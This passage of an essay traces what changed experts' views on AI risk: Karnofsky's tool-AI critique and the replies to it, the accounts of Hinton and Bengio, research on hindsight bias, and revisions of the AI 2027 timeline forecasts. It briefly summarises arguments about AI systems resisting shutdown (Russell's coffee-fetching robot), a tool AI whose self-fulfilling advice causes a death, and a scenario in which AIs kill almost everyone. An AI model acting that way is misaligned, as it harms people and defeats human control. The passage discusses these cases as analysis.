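He also thought the Institute was badly run. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, against a budget of $541,080. It had few objective achievements, and no impressive expert had clearly endorsed its arguments.

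The missing endorsements mattered most to him. He believed that any important topic probably had a community of real experts somewhere. If those experts didn't support the Institute, he presumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. The tool idea was his best guess at those counterarguments.

Karnofsky ended by saying what might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and said he might also reconsider if the Institute secured "more impressive achievements and/or endorsements".

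### Why he came to accept the risk

Karnofsky (2016) summarised his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gave a fuller account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote that the most important cause was learning that the experts had no strong hidden counterarguments.

He began to suspect this in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the Institute's concerns or feared looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing those concerns. In June 2014 he wrote that he currently guessed people were neglecting the problem without good reason.

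Then Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky called its reception his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving AI the right values. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, and noticed that no AI researcher was making his tool argument. In early 2015, reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong.

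Some invented figures show why the reception could move him so far. Suppose he had thought it 70% likely that experts had strong counterarguments. Their earlier silence was weak evidence against this, because experts who had never considered the subject would also have been silent. A famous book gave them a reason to speak. Suppose experts with strong counterarguments had an 80% chance of now stating them, and there was a 5% chance that such arguments would appear otherwise. Hearing none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers his 70% to 33%.

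Karnofsky listed several less important causes, without ranking them against each other:

- Progress in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding success, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. It also made him doubt that people would be able to inspect a system's reasoning.
- He had come to trust the effective altruism community, people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many of them had taken AI risk seriously for years.
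- He had become more hopeful about speculative, long-term projects, partly from reading history.
- MIRI had corrected some of the organisational faults he had named, especially its lack of focus.

He also came to expect transformative AI sooner, but this happened during 2015, after he had accepted the risk.

Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because of evidence about what other people thought, not because of a critic's argument or an AI development. He had known the Institute's arguments since 2007, and no benchmark could have shown him whether experts were keeping objections to themselves. An observer choosing only between arguments and AI developments might credit *Superintelligence*, because it was full of arguments, or deep learning, because it was advancing quickly at the time, but by Karnofsky's account neither was the main cause.

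Karnofsky's case is mixed evidence on whether argument changes minds in this field. He talked with the Institute's supporters for years without being persuaded. He wrote that he changed his mind because of new observations, not because he had suddenly noticed a fallacy in his old view. But those observations were about arguments, because he had seen that the people best placed to refute a claim had a good opportunity to do so and had not.

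Another, less flattering explanation is that famous admirers had made the subject respectable. Karnofsky considered whether he had resisted the idea to avoid being associated with low-status people, and answered that "subjectively, it doesn't feel like this was the case".

### How the Institute answered him

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the 2012 criticism. He conceded that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. He thought the rest, including the tool argument, were incorrect, but conceded that the Institute had not clearly answered them in writing.

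Muehlhauser then listed recent improvements. The Institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. He was describing changes since September 2011, eight months before Karnofsky's essay appeared, although the list looks like a response to it. Karnofsky had raised some of his complaints with the Institute in a 2011 interview, so earlier criticism may have helped. Muehlhauser's own explanation was that previous managers had neglected what any beginner's guide to running a non-profit recommends.

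The essay is a more plausible cause of the focus that Karnofsky noticed later. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Eliezer Yudkowsky planning to write up open problems in Friendly AI while other staff organised workshops. But Muehlhauser had said in 2012 that the Institute had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and people for a research team. It might have turned to research once it had both, even without Karnofsky's influence.

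The effect of the tool argument is easier to trace. *Tools versus agents* appeared within a week of the essay and pointed out that people would depend heavily on the tool's summaries of its own plans. If the tool advises them to fund one laboratory and email a certain politician, they can't judge the plan without an honest and understandable account of where it leads.

Yudkowsky replied in June that a safe tool would need most of the same research as a safe agent, because both must model the world, understand what the user wants and search for good plans. The search would have to be inventive, since no program could check every possible action. Explaining the results would also be hard. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. A tool rewarded for accurate predictions may also make self-fulfilling ones. In an example Yudkowsky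 borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also denied that the Institute had been negligent. He wrote that many people had an "obvious" solution to AI risk, and that these solutions were all different. Leading researchers had not proposed tools, and the standard AI textbook did not mention them when it discussed the risk.

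In July 2012, Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky's whole essay in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He added that even if the first six teams to build advanced AI made only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. In the comments, he counted 13,940 words of official responses, well under the 50,000 that Karnofsky had offered to read.

Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave tool AI about six pages. He argued that ordinary software is safe because programmers know roughly what it will do, whereas a superintelligent tool would have to search for solutions that nobody had imagined. It might find one that meets the stated criterion in a disastrous way. It might also make plans while searching, such as acquiring more computing power to search better. He thought it could be safer to design an agent deliberately than to have one emerge by accident.

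*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading-group guide from December 2014, questioned whether a powerful tool would have to choose its words for their effect on the world. A program that describes the consequences of a user's plan could choose them only for accuracy. The guide also noted that people might be so slow compared with AI that there would be strong pressure to remove them from decisions. Companies later built language models that mostly answered questions, and then agents that act on the answers.

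Language models can't have caused these responses. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and the 2012 replies came a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also named Karnofsky and addressed his points in turn, which is nearly conclusive evidence that his criticism prompted their replies.

The book is a slightly weaker case because Bostrom had already co-written a paper on oracles, systems that answer questions, and would surely have discussed them anyway. But Karnofsky had complained that people confused tools with oracles, and Bostrom treated them separately. The reading-group guide says Karnofsky's essay was probably not the first discussion of such systems, but credits it with prompting many responses. The essay probably influenced the book, either directly or through the debate it started.

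Yudkowsky and Bostrom responded to the criticism with a reasoned defence. They kept their position but improved the public case for it. Surveys of their views in 2011 and 2014 would have shown almost no change, and so would have missed the effect of the criticism.

Karnofsky may in turn owe more to these replies than he realised. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he doubted his tool argument partly because AI researchers weren't making it, which he said he had noticed after *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point to him in 2012. Yudkowsky had also argued that people would struggle to understand a powerful system's reasoning, and Karnofsky came to believe this because of deep learning. He wrote that he had already recognised the possibility, linking to the 2012 discussion, but had felt it was unlikely. Yudkowsky's argument and the progress in deep learning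 may therefore have caused this smaller change together. An observer can't tell from his account whether Karnofsky would have drawn the same lesson from deep learning without reading Yudkowsky's reply.

### People who credit events

Most accounts are much shorter than Karnofsky's, and many attribute the change to progress in AI. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he wrote that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, once he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. He then joined OpenAI to work on safety.

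Aaronson also defended his earlier position. He wrote that Yudkowsky had seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, and that neither of them foresaw that larger neural networks would be enough. If so, Aaronson was right to reject part of what he heard in 2009, and the event only partly proved Yudkowsky correct. It changed Aaronson's view of the timing much more than his view of the danger. He had given a probability of about 2% to the classic scenario, in which an AI with the wrong goal destroys humanity.

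He made a mistake similar to Karnofsky's, taking experts' inaction as a sign of knowledge they didn't have. In 2014 it occurred to him that somebody could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away, or longer, but no longer believed this. He attributed the change to the abilities of recent language models and also to his own thinking about the advantages of digital systems. Thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them almost instantly, which brains cannot do.

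Hinton had considered the problem of controlling AI long before 2023. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at a scientific meeting. Hinton thought that human-level AI was decades away. Asked about controlling it, he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with a baby's influence over its mother as a possible exception. In 2023 he used much the same argument to explain his alarm. In August 2025 he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and baby were the best example he knew of the weaker party having control. Language models seem to have changed his forecast of when the problem would arrive much more than his view of the problem itself.

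Bengio had also heard the arguments. In October 2019 he took part in a public online debate in which Russell argued that even a robot with the simple goal of fetching coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disagreed. In a December 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Bengio said that he should have seen the danger much earlier. He said his turning point was ChatGPT and worry about his grandson's future.

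LeCun saw the same language models and remained unconvinced, so their release was not enough to persuade every expert who had heard the case for concern. Other beliefs must have affected how each man interpreted them. When OpenAI explained its new rules in 2026, it likewise cited incidents and test results as causes, but not the older arguments it had used to interpret them. Events are easy to date and point to, but a person may have relied on an argument for so long that they forget someone had to make it.

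### What psychologists have found

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned whether people can explain their own choices. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

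Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common-sense theories about what usually causes such choices. In several experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants did. If this applies to views on AI, an expert whose views changed in early 2023 might name ChatGPT because it is the obvious explanation, which a stranger would also have guessed.

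Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that some of these tests were unfair because each shopper saw only one arrangement, while the experimenters could compare them. A researcher who spends years considering an argument also has far more to report than someone who spends a minute choosing stockings. But later work suggests that people can be wrong about more serious matters. In a 2012 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people filled in a survey of moral opinions, and the experimenters then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements they had rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the opinion they had just given.

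An experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) is closer to the subject of AI criticism. They asked high-school students for their views on social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in small groups. Each group also included a student secretly working for the experimenters, who had prepared good arguments for the other side. These arguments changed many students' minds. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that the answers would be checked. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered well. Those who had changed their minds remembered their old views as much closer to their new ones. Among them, students who had supported busing recalled, on average, that they had opposed it.

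According to Nisbett and Wilson's summary, none of the students said the discussion had changed their position. If researchers respond the same way, a critic who persuades them may get no credit, because they will sincerely say they had always thought so. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found a similar bias in 2018. People who had changed their beliefs about spanking children after reading a one-sided text tended to recall their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been.

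Baruch Fischhoff's research on hindsight suggests that people may also underestimate how much events changed their minds. In a 1975 experiment, he gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had been told that the British won, and were asked to judge from the other facts alone, put it at 57%.

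Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then studied memories of real forecasts. They asked students to estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about two-thirds of the students asked within a couple of weeks, and 84% of those asked after three to six months, remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. A 2004 review by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's original experiment in 2021 and found the bias again.

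A researcher who was astonished by GPT-3 in 2020 might therefore remember in 2026 that they had roughly expected it, and conclude that it had not changed their views. Karnofsky and Aaronson instead reported that events had surprised them. Their accounts are more credible because they go against the usual bias and against each man's interest in appearing to have been right.

### How much written records help

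AI researchers write a great deal, so an observer need not rely on their memories. This deals fairly well with the problems that Goethals, Reckman and Fischhoff found. If Aaronson misremembered his 2009 position, others could check it against the recording, which people on Twitter posted in 2023. Karnofsky's posts from 2010 and 2012 show that he had always taken the general issue seriously, so it would be wrong to say that he once thought AI was harmless.

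Records are also better evidence than other people's impressions. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) begins with Yudkowsky saying that he had missed any long public statement of Karnofsky's views on the subject. Muehlhauser added that he had apparently been wrong the last time he guessed them. Both had been arguing with Karnofsky for at least a year and a half.

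But an explanation written down right away can still be wrong. The shoppers in the stocking study gave their reasons on the spot. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who reviewed research on such reports in 1980, concluded that people can describe their thoughts quite accurately during a task or just after it, but are less reliable when asked to explain why they did something. A note reading "I read the critic's essay today and can't answer its second point" is therefore better evidence than a later statement that the essay was decisive. Such notes are rare, and even the *AI 2027* forecasters, who document their work in unusual detail, have written that they forgot some of their reasons.

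Karnofsky's records support the main part of his explanation. He wrote in 2012 that impressive endorsements might change his mind, two years before any arrived, so he did not invent this reason afterwards. He may still have been mistaken about himself both times. Someone who believes he follows expert opinion will predict that experts will change his mind, and will later credit them even if his view changed for another reason.

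The records give less support to his ranking of the steps. He called the reception of *Superintelligence* the most dramatic, but by June 2014, before the book was out, he already thought people were more likely to be neglecting the problem than to have good reason to ignore it, apparently because of his conversations with people in machine learning. The book's reception may have felt more dramatic because it was public and sudden, while the conversations had changed his mind gradually.

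## What moved the AI 2027 forecasts?

The *AI 2027* forecasters left a fuller record of their changing views than Karnofsky or Aaronson did. They published numbers with dates attached, explained most of the changes, and answered their most detailed critic in public.

### The scenario and its model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years of AI in detail. In its scenario, AI systems speed up AI research and approach full automation of coding early in 2027. About a year later they become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the companies keep racing and their AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and makes its AIs safe.

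Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he then founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his 2021 scenario, which had turned out fairly accurate. His co-authors on AI 2027 were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo thought 2027 was about right, and that near the end of the project he specialised in forecasting dates. By then, moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work, so the published forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The forecasting model could therefore be faulty even if the original reason for choosing 2027 was sound.

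The model in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One variant uses time horizons estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes half the time. The variant extends the trend in time horizons until AI can do very long tasks. The other variant, called benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for everything a real job requires that the benchmark leaves out. Both variants assume that research goes faster as AI does more of it.

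The forecasts depend heavily on whether the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling at a steady pace, or superexponentially, with each doubling faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. Ten doublings take 50 months at a steady pace, 40 if each takes 5% less time than the one before, and 33 if each takes 10% less. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, before counting any help from AI researchers.

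The year in the title AI 2027 was roughly its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. Readers often took it as the date by which the authors thought AI was more likely than not to arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is when the chances first add up to more than 50%.

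### How the two medians moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median forecasts both men made up to January 2026 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The later rows come from the project's updates during 2026.

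| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | About 2050, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded |
| February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, helped by events |
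| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None recorded |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Several methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors | Mainly a METR report on Anthropic |

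| Date | Lifland's median | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Views similar to Karnofsky's, and distrust of a field that attracts people with early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgets exactly; probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgets; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
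| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding agents |
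| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors | Mainly a METR report on Anthropic |

These reasons are not equally reliable. The project mostly quotes what Kokotajlo wrote at the time. It does the same for Lifland's first two entries, but otherwise gives the reasons he remembered in January 2026. Lifland admits he has forgotten why he moved his median from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035. His admission makes the rest of his account more credible, since people easily misremember their old views, but his account doesn't explain those 15 years, which are about half of the total change in his median between 2021 and the publication of *AI 2027*.

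### The moves before publication

Kokotajlo's largest shift, from a median of about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, is also one of the worst documented. OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer, and in September Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, shared a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Either could have prompted the shift. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because a point of no return could come before AGI.

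The reason for his 2022 move to 2027 is similarly unclear. He joined OpenAI that year, though the project's history gives both early and late 2022 as the date. By December he could use ChatGPT, as anyone could, and might have seen the unreleased GPT-4. He might also have adopted his new colleagues' expectations.

The cause of Lifland's first shift is much easier to identify, because he wrote at the time that AI systems had beaten a forecast he remembered making. In July 2022 he said that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

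In 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI safety because the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. In 2024, spending time with such people seems to have helped bring his own AGI date forward. They may have had good arguments, or their confidence may have influenced him.

Kokotajlo's move in February 2025 is the clearest recorded example of an argument and events changing a forecast together. He gave many reasons but said the main one was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. He added that he was probably convinced because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and reports in late 2024 suggested that scaling it up was bringing smaller gains than companies had hoped. On this account, the argument persuaded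 him because events had already made its conclusion plausible. He didn't say whether the slowdown would have changed his date without the argument.

Lifland's dates are some evidence that the slowdown alone would not have been enough to move Kokotajlo. It should have pushed both men later, but the same modelling work moved Lifland earlier, from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December and 2031 in April, partly because its early results were sooner than he expected. A shared model that gave dates between their two medians can explain why one moved later and the other earlier, and why the gap between them shrank from eight years to three. High RE-Bench scores also moved Lifland, so the model was only part of the reason. The argument came from colleagues who thought Kokotajlo's date was too early, rather than from hostile critics.

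### titotal's critique

The model's best-known critic is a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through its assumptions and its code, which ran to only about 300 lines. Lifland read the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He then replied in public on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo:

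| titotal's objection | The authors' response |
|---|---|
| A graph they had shared on Twitter did not show the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Accepted, with an apology |
| One argument for superexponential growth, about public and internal models, was weak | Accepted; they agreed to remove it |
| The RE-Bench forecasts did not fit the trend in time horizons | Accepted; they thought it plausible that the model should drop RE-Bench |
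| The write-up called one case "exponential" although automated research made it faster than that | Accepted as poor communication |
| Superexponential growth had no empirical support | Rejected; they thought a forecast had to include important factors even without good data |
| The formula for superexponential growth was arbitrary | Partly accepted, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible |
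| The authors adjusted the RE-Bench forecast by judgement instead of using the fitted curve | Rejected, though they agreed to explain the adjustment better |
| The model handled early speedups, from AI that helps researchers before it can replace them, badly | Not examined closely; the speedups seemed reasonable to them |
| The model was too complicated | Rejected |

The AI 2027 team awarded titotal $500 from a bounty program for finding mistakes. They maintained that their model was still the best available and challenged others to improve on it. The first version of their reply also said that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes could plausibly move it significantly.

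Fully accepting titotal's objection to superexponential growth would have had a large effect on the forecast. At the time, the model gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said the figure would be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for someone very confident that growth was not inherently superexponential. His estimate is the closest the exchange comes to a model run that isolates one of titotal's points, but the authors rejected that point.

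The reply didn't satisfy one reader, who complained that the authors seemed to have tuned the model's details until it agreed with their intuitions, and had presented it too much like a straightforward extrapolation. Lifland said he had tried not to tune it but probably had done so to some extent. He considered adding a disclaimer, but worried that it would make some readers dismiss the forecast altogether. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project added one, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The disclaimer matches the complaint so closely that the June discussion almost certainly contributed to it, though no forecast date changed as a result.

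### The update before the critique

The AI 2027 team had already revised the model on 8 June, eleven days before titotal's critique appeared, without announcing it. In April, the model's two variants had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. After the update, they gave 2029 and 2030. An observer who compared the April model with the late-June version could easily credit the critique with a two-year correction made before it was published.

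Despite the dates, titotal's private criticism could have prompted some of the changes, since titotal had corresponded with the authors about errors and had written most of the essay before 8 June. Lifland apologised for making the update quietly but did not explain what had led to it. titotal thought the new version dealt with some of the objections but left most of them unanswered. That would be expected whether the authors had acted on a few of titotal's points or had found the same faults themselves.

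### Lifland's two years

In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 because of "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". No other entry in either history gives mistakes in the model as a reason, so this one is the best place to look for titotal's influence.

The corrections probably include the June update. Lifland said in the discussion of titotal's essay that this update had already made his own dates a bit later. The corrections may also include changes he made afterwards in response to the essay. Only those later changes are clearly due to titotal, and Lifland did not separate them from the June update.

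"Uplift" is the field's word for how much AI speeds up people's work, so "downlift" should mean that it slows them down. Lifland was probably referring to a trial METR published that month. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%. If AI was slowing good programmers down in early 2025, it was unlikely to be speeding up AI research by much.

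It is unclear how much of Lifland's two-year shift came from the corrections and how much from the trial. He had never trusted the model completely. In April he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, two or three years later than the model did, partly to allow for mistakes he had not found. Because of that allowance, his forecast should move less than the model's when someone finds a mistake. The corrections moved the model by two years in June. If they moved Lifland half as far, they would explain one year of his shift and the trial would explain the other. If they moved him the full two years, the trial would explain none of it. One half is only a guess, though, and he may have given both reasons without having a precise split in mind.

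He had already assumed that some criticism like titotal's would turn out to be right, so a small change in his median would not have shown that he was ignoring the criticism.

### Kokotajlo's later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 before the critique came out. When the reply to it was published in June, he had not yet studied the updated model in depth or worked it into his views. He next changed his median in August, to the end of 2029, and linked the change to a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

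The reasoning he endorsed appears to be Greenblatt's (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but no very large jump had followed. Progress was still faster than before, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Forecasts moved later only because some people had expected even faster progress.

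The 2025 models were therefore the main cause of this move, but Kokotajlo needed an expectation to compare them with, and Greenblatt helped him make the comparison. In November, Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for moving his forecast to 2030, saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario on quantitative measures, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

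Kokotajlo did not mention titotal in either explanation. His median depended less on the model than Lifland's did, so corrections to the model would have had less effect on him. They may still have had some effect, because he had followed the model's benchmarks-and-gaps argument in February.

### A new model in December

The team replaced its old model at the end of 2025. The new one put full automation of coding three to five years later, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups to AI research before that point. Lifland had already moved his median to 2035 in November because of the new model's early results.

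Several things could have led the team to lower those speedups. titotal had criticised how the old model handled them, and METR's trial had measured something closely related. Models released during 2025 had not produced the rapid acceleration in the scenario. The team had also spent months rebuilding the model and might have changed the assumption anyway. A revision that matches a criticism would normally be evidence that the critic prompted it, but this one is equally good evidence that the trial did.

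The new model did not satisfy critics of its predecessor's complexity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offered an alternative with 8 parameters, compared with the new model's 33. It also criticized the new model because changing a single parameter, for how quickly doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. titotal had objected to much the same assumption seven or eight months earlier.

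The team eventually changed its method. In August 2026 it called this disagreement about superexponential growth a huge weakness of relying on time horizons, and gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028.

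Both critics had identified the weakness that this change addressed, so they likely had some influence. But the team also had new data, including surveys of Anthropic's employees that it could not have used in 2025. The dates themselves became only slightly earlier, so the medians alone don't show any influence from the critics.

### How newspapers reported the delay

The December model attracted more press coverage than the earlier revisions. Newspapers including the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* reported that a leading expert had pushed back the date by which AI might destroy humanity. The *Irish Examiner*'s "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and gave 2034 as their new horizon for superintelligence.

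In January 2026 the AI Futures Project objected to three mistakes in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output with every parameter set to its median. Several presented the date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's parameters by default.

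Together, these mistakes made the change in the forecasts look about twice as large as it was. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. A reader would have thought that Kokotajlo had moved superintelligence from 2027 to 2034, and a critic could have taken credit for a seven-year change that neither man made.

The authors accepted some blame. They had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first. They had also added a note to *AI 2027* in November explaining that 2027 was their mode.

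### The return to earlier dates

Forecasts that had moved later for most of 2025 moved back in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these reasons:

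- METR had revised its measurements of time horizons, and the new version showed a faster trend.
- New models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.
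- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.
- Some company researchers whom the team respected were still predicting very early automation, though the team gave this little weight.

Nearly all of this is evidence about AI's progress, and the update doesn't name any critics, but judgement also mattered. If the doubling time stays at four months, going from a one-year to a three-year horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. On that assumption, more than a third of Kokotajlo's move came from a decision about how to interpret one impressive model.

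FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) observes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all drifted towards the company's position during 2025, and that the first two then "snapped back". If FutureSearch's arguments had persuaded them, a few months of faster progress should not have undone so much of the change. Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to have moved mostly in response to events, both in 2025 and when they moved back.

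The latest update came on 10 November 2026. A few days earlier, METR had published an investigation of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

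Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

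The forecasters called the METR report the biggest single influence on this change. Their claim is unusually easy to check without relying on their memory of being surprised, because their August forecasts had covered the same quantity. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance.

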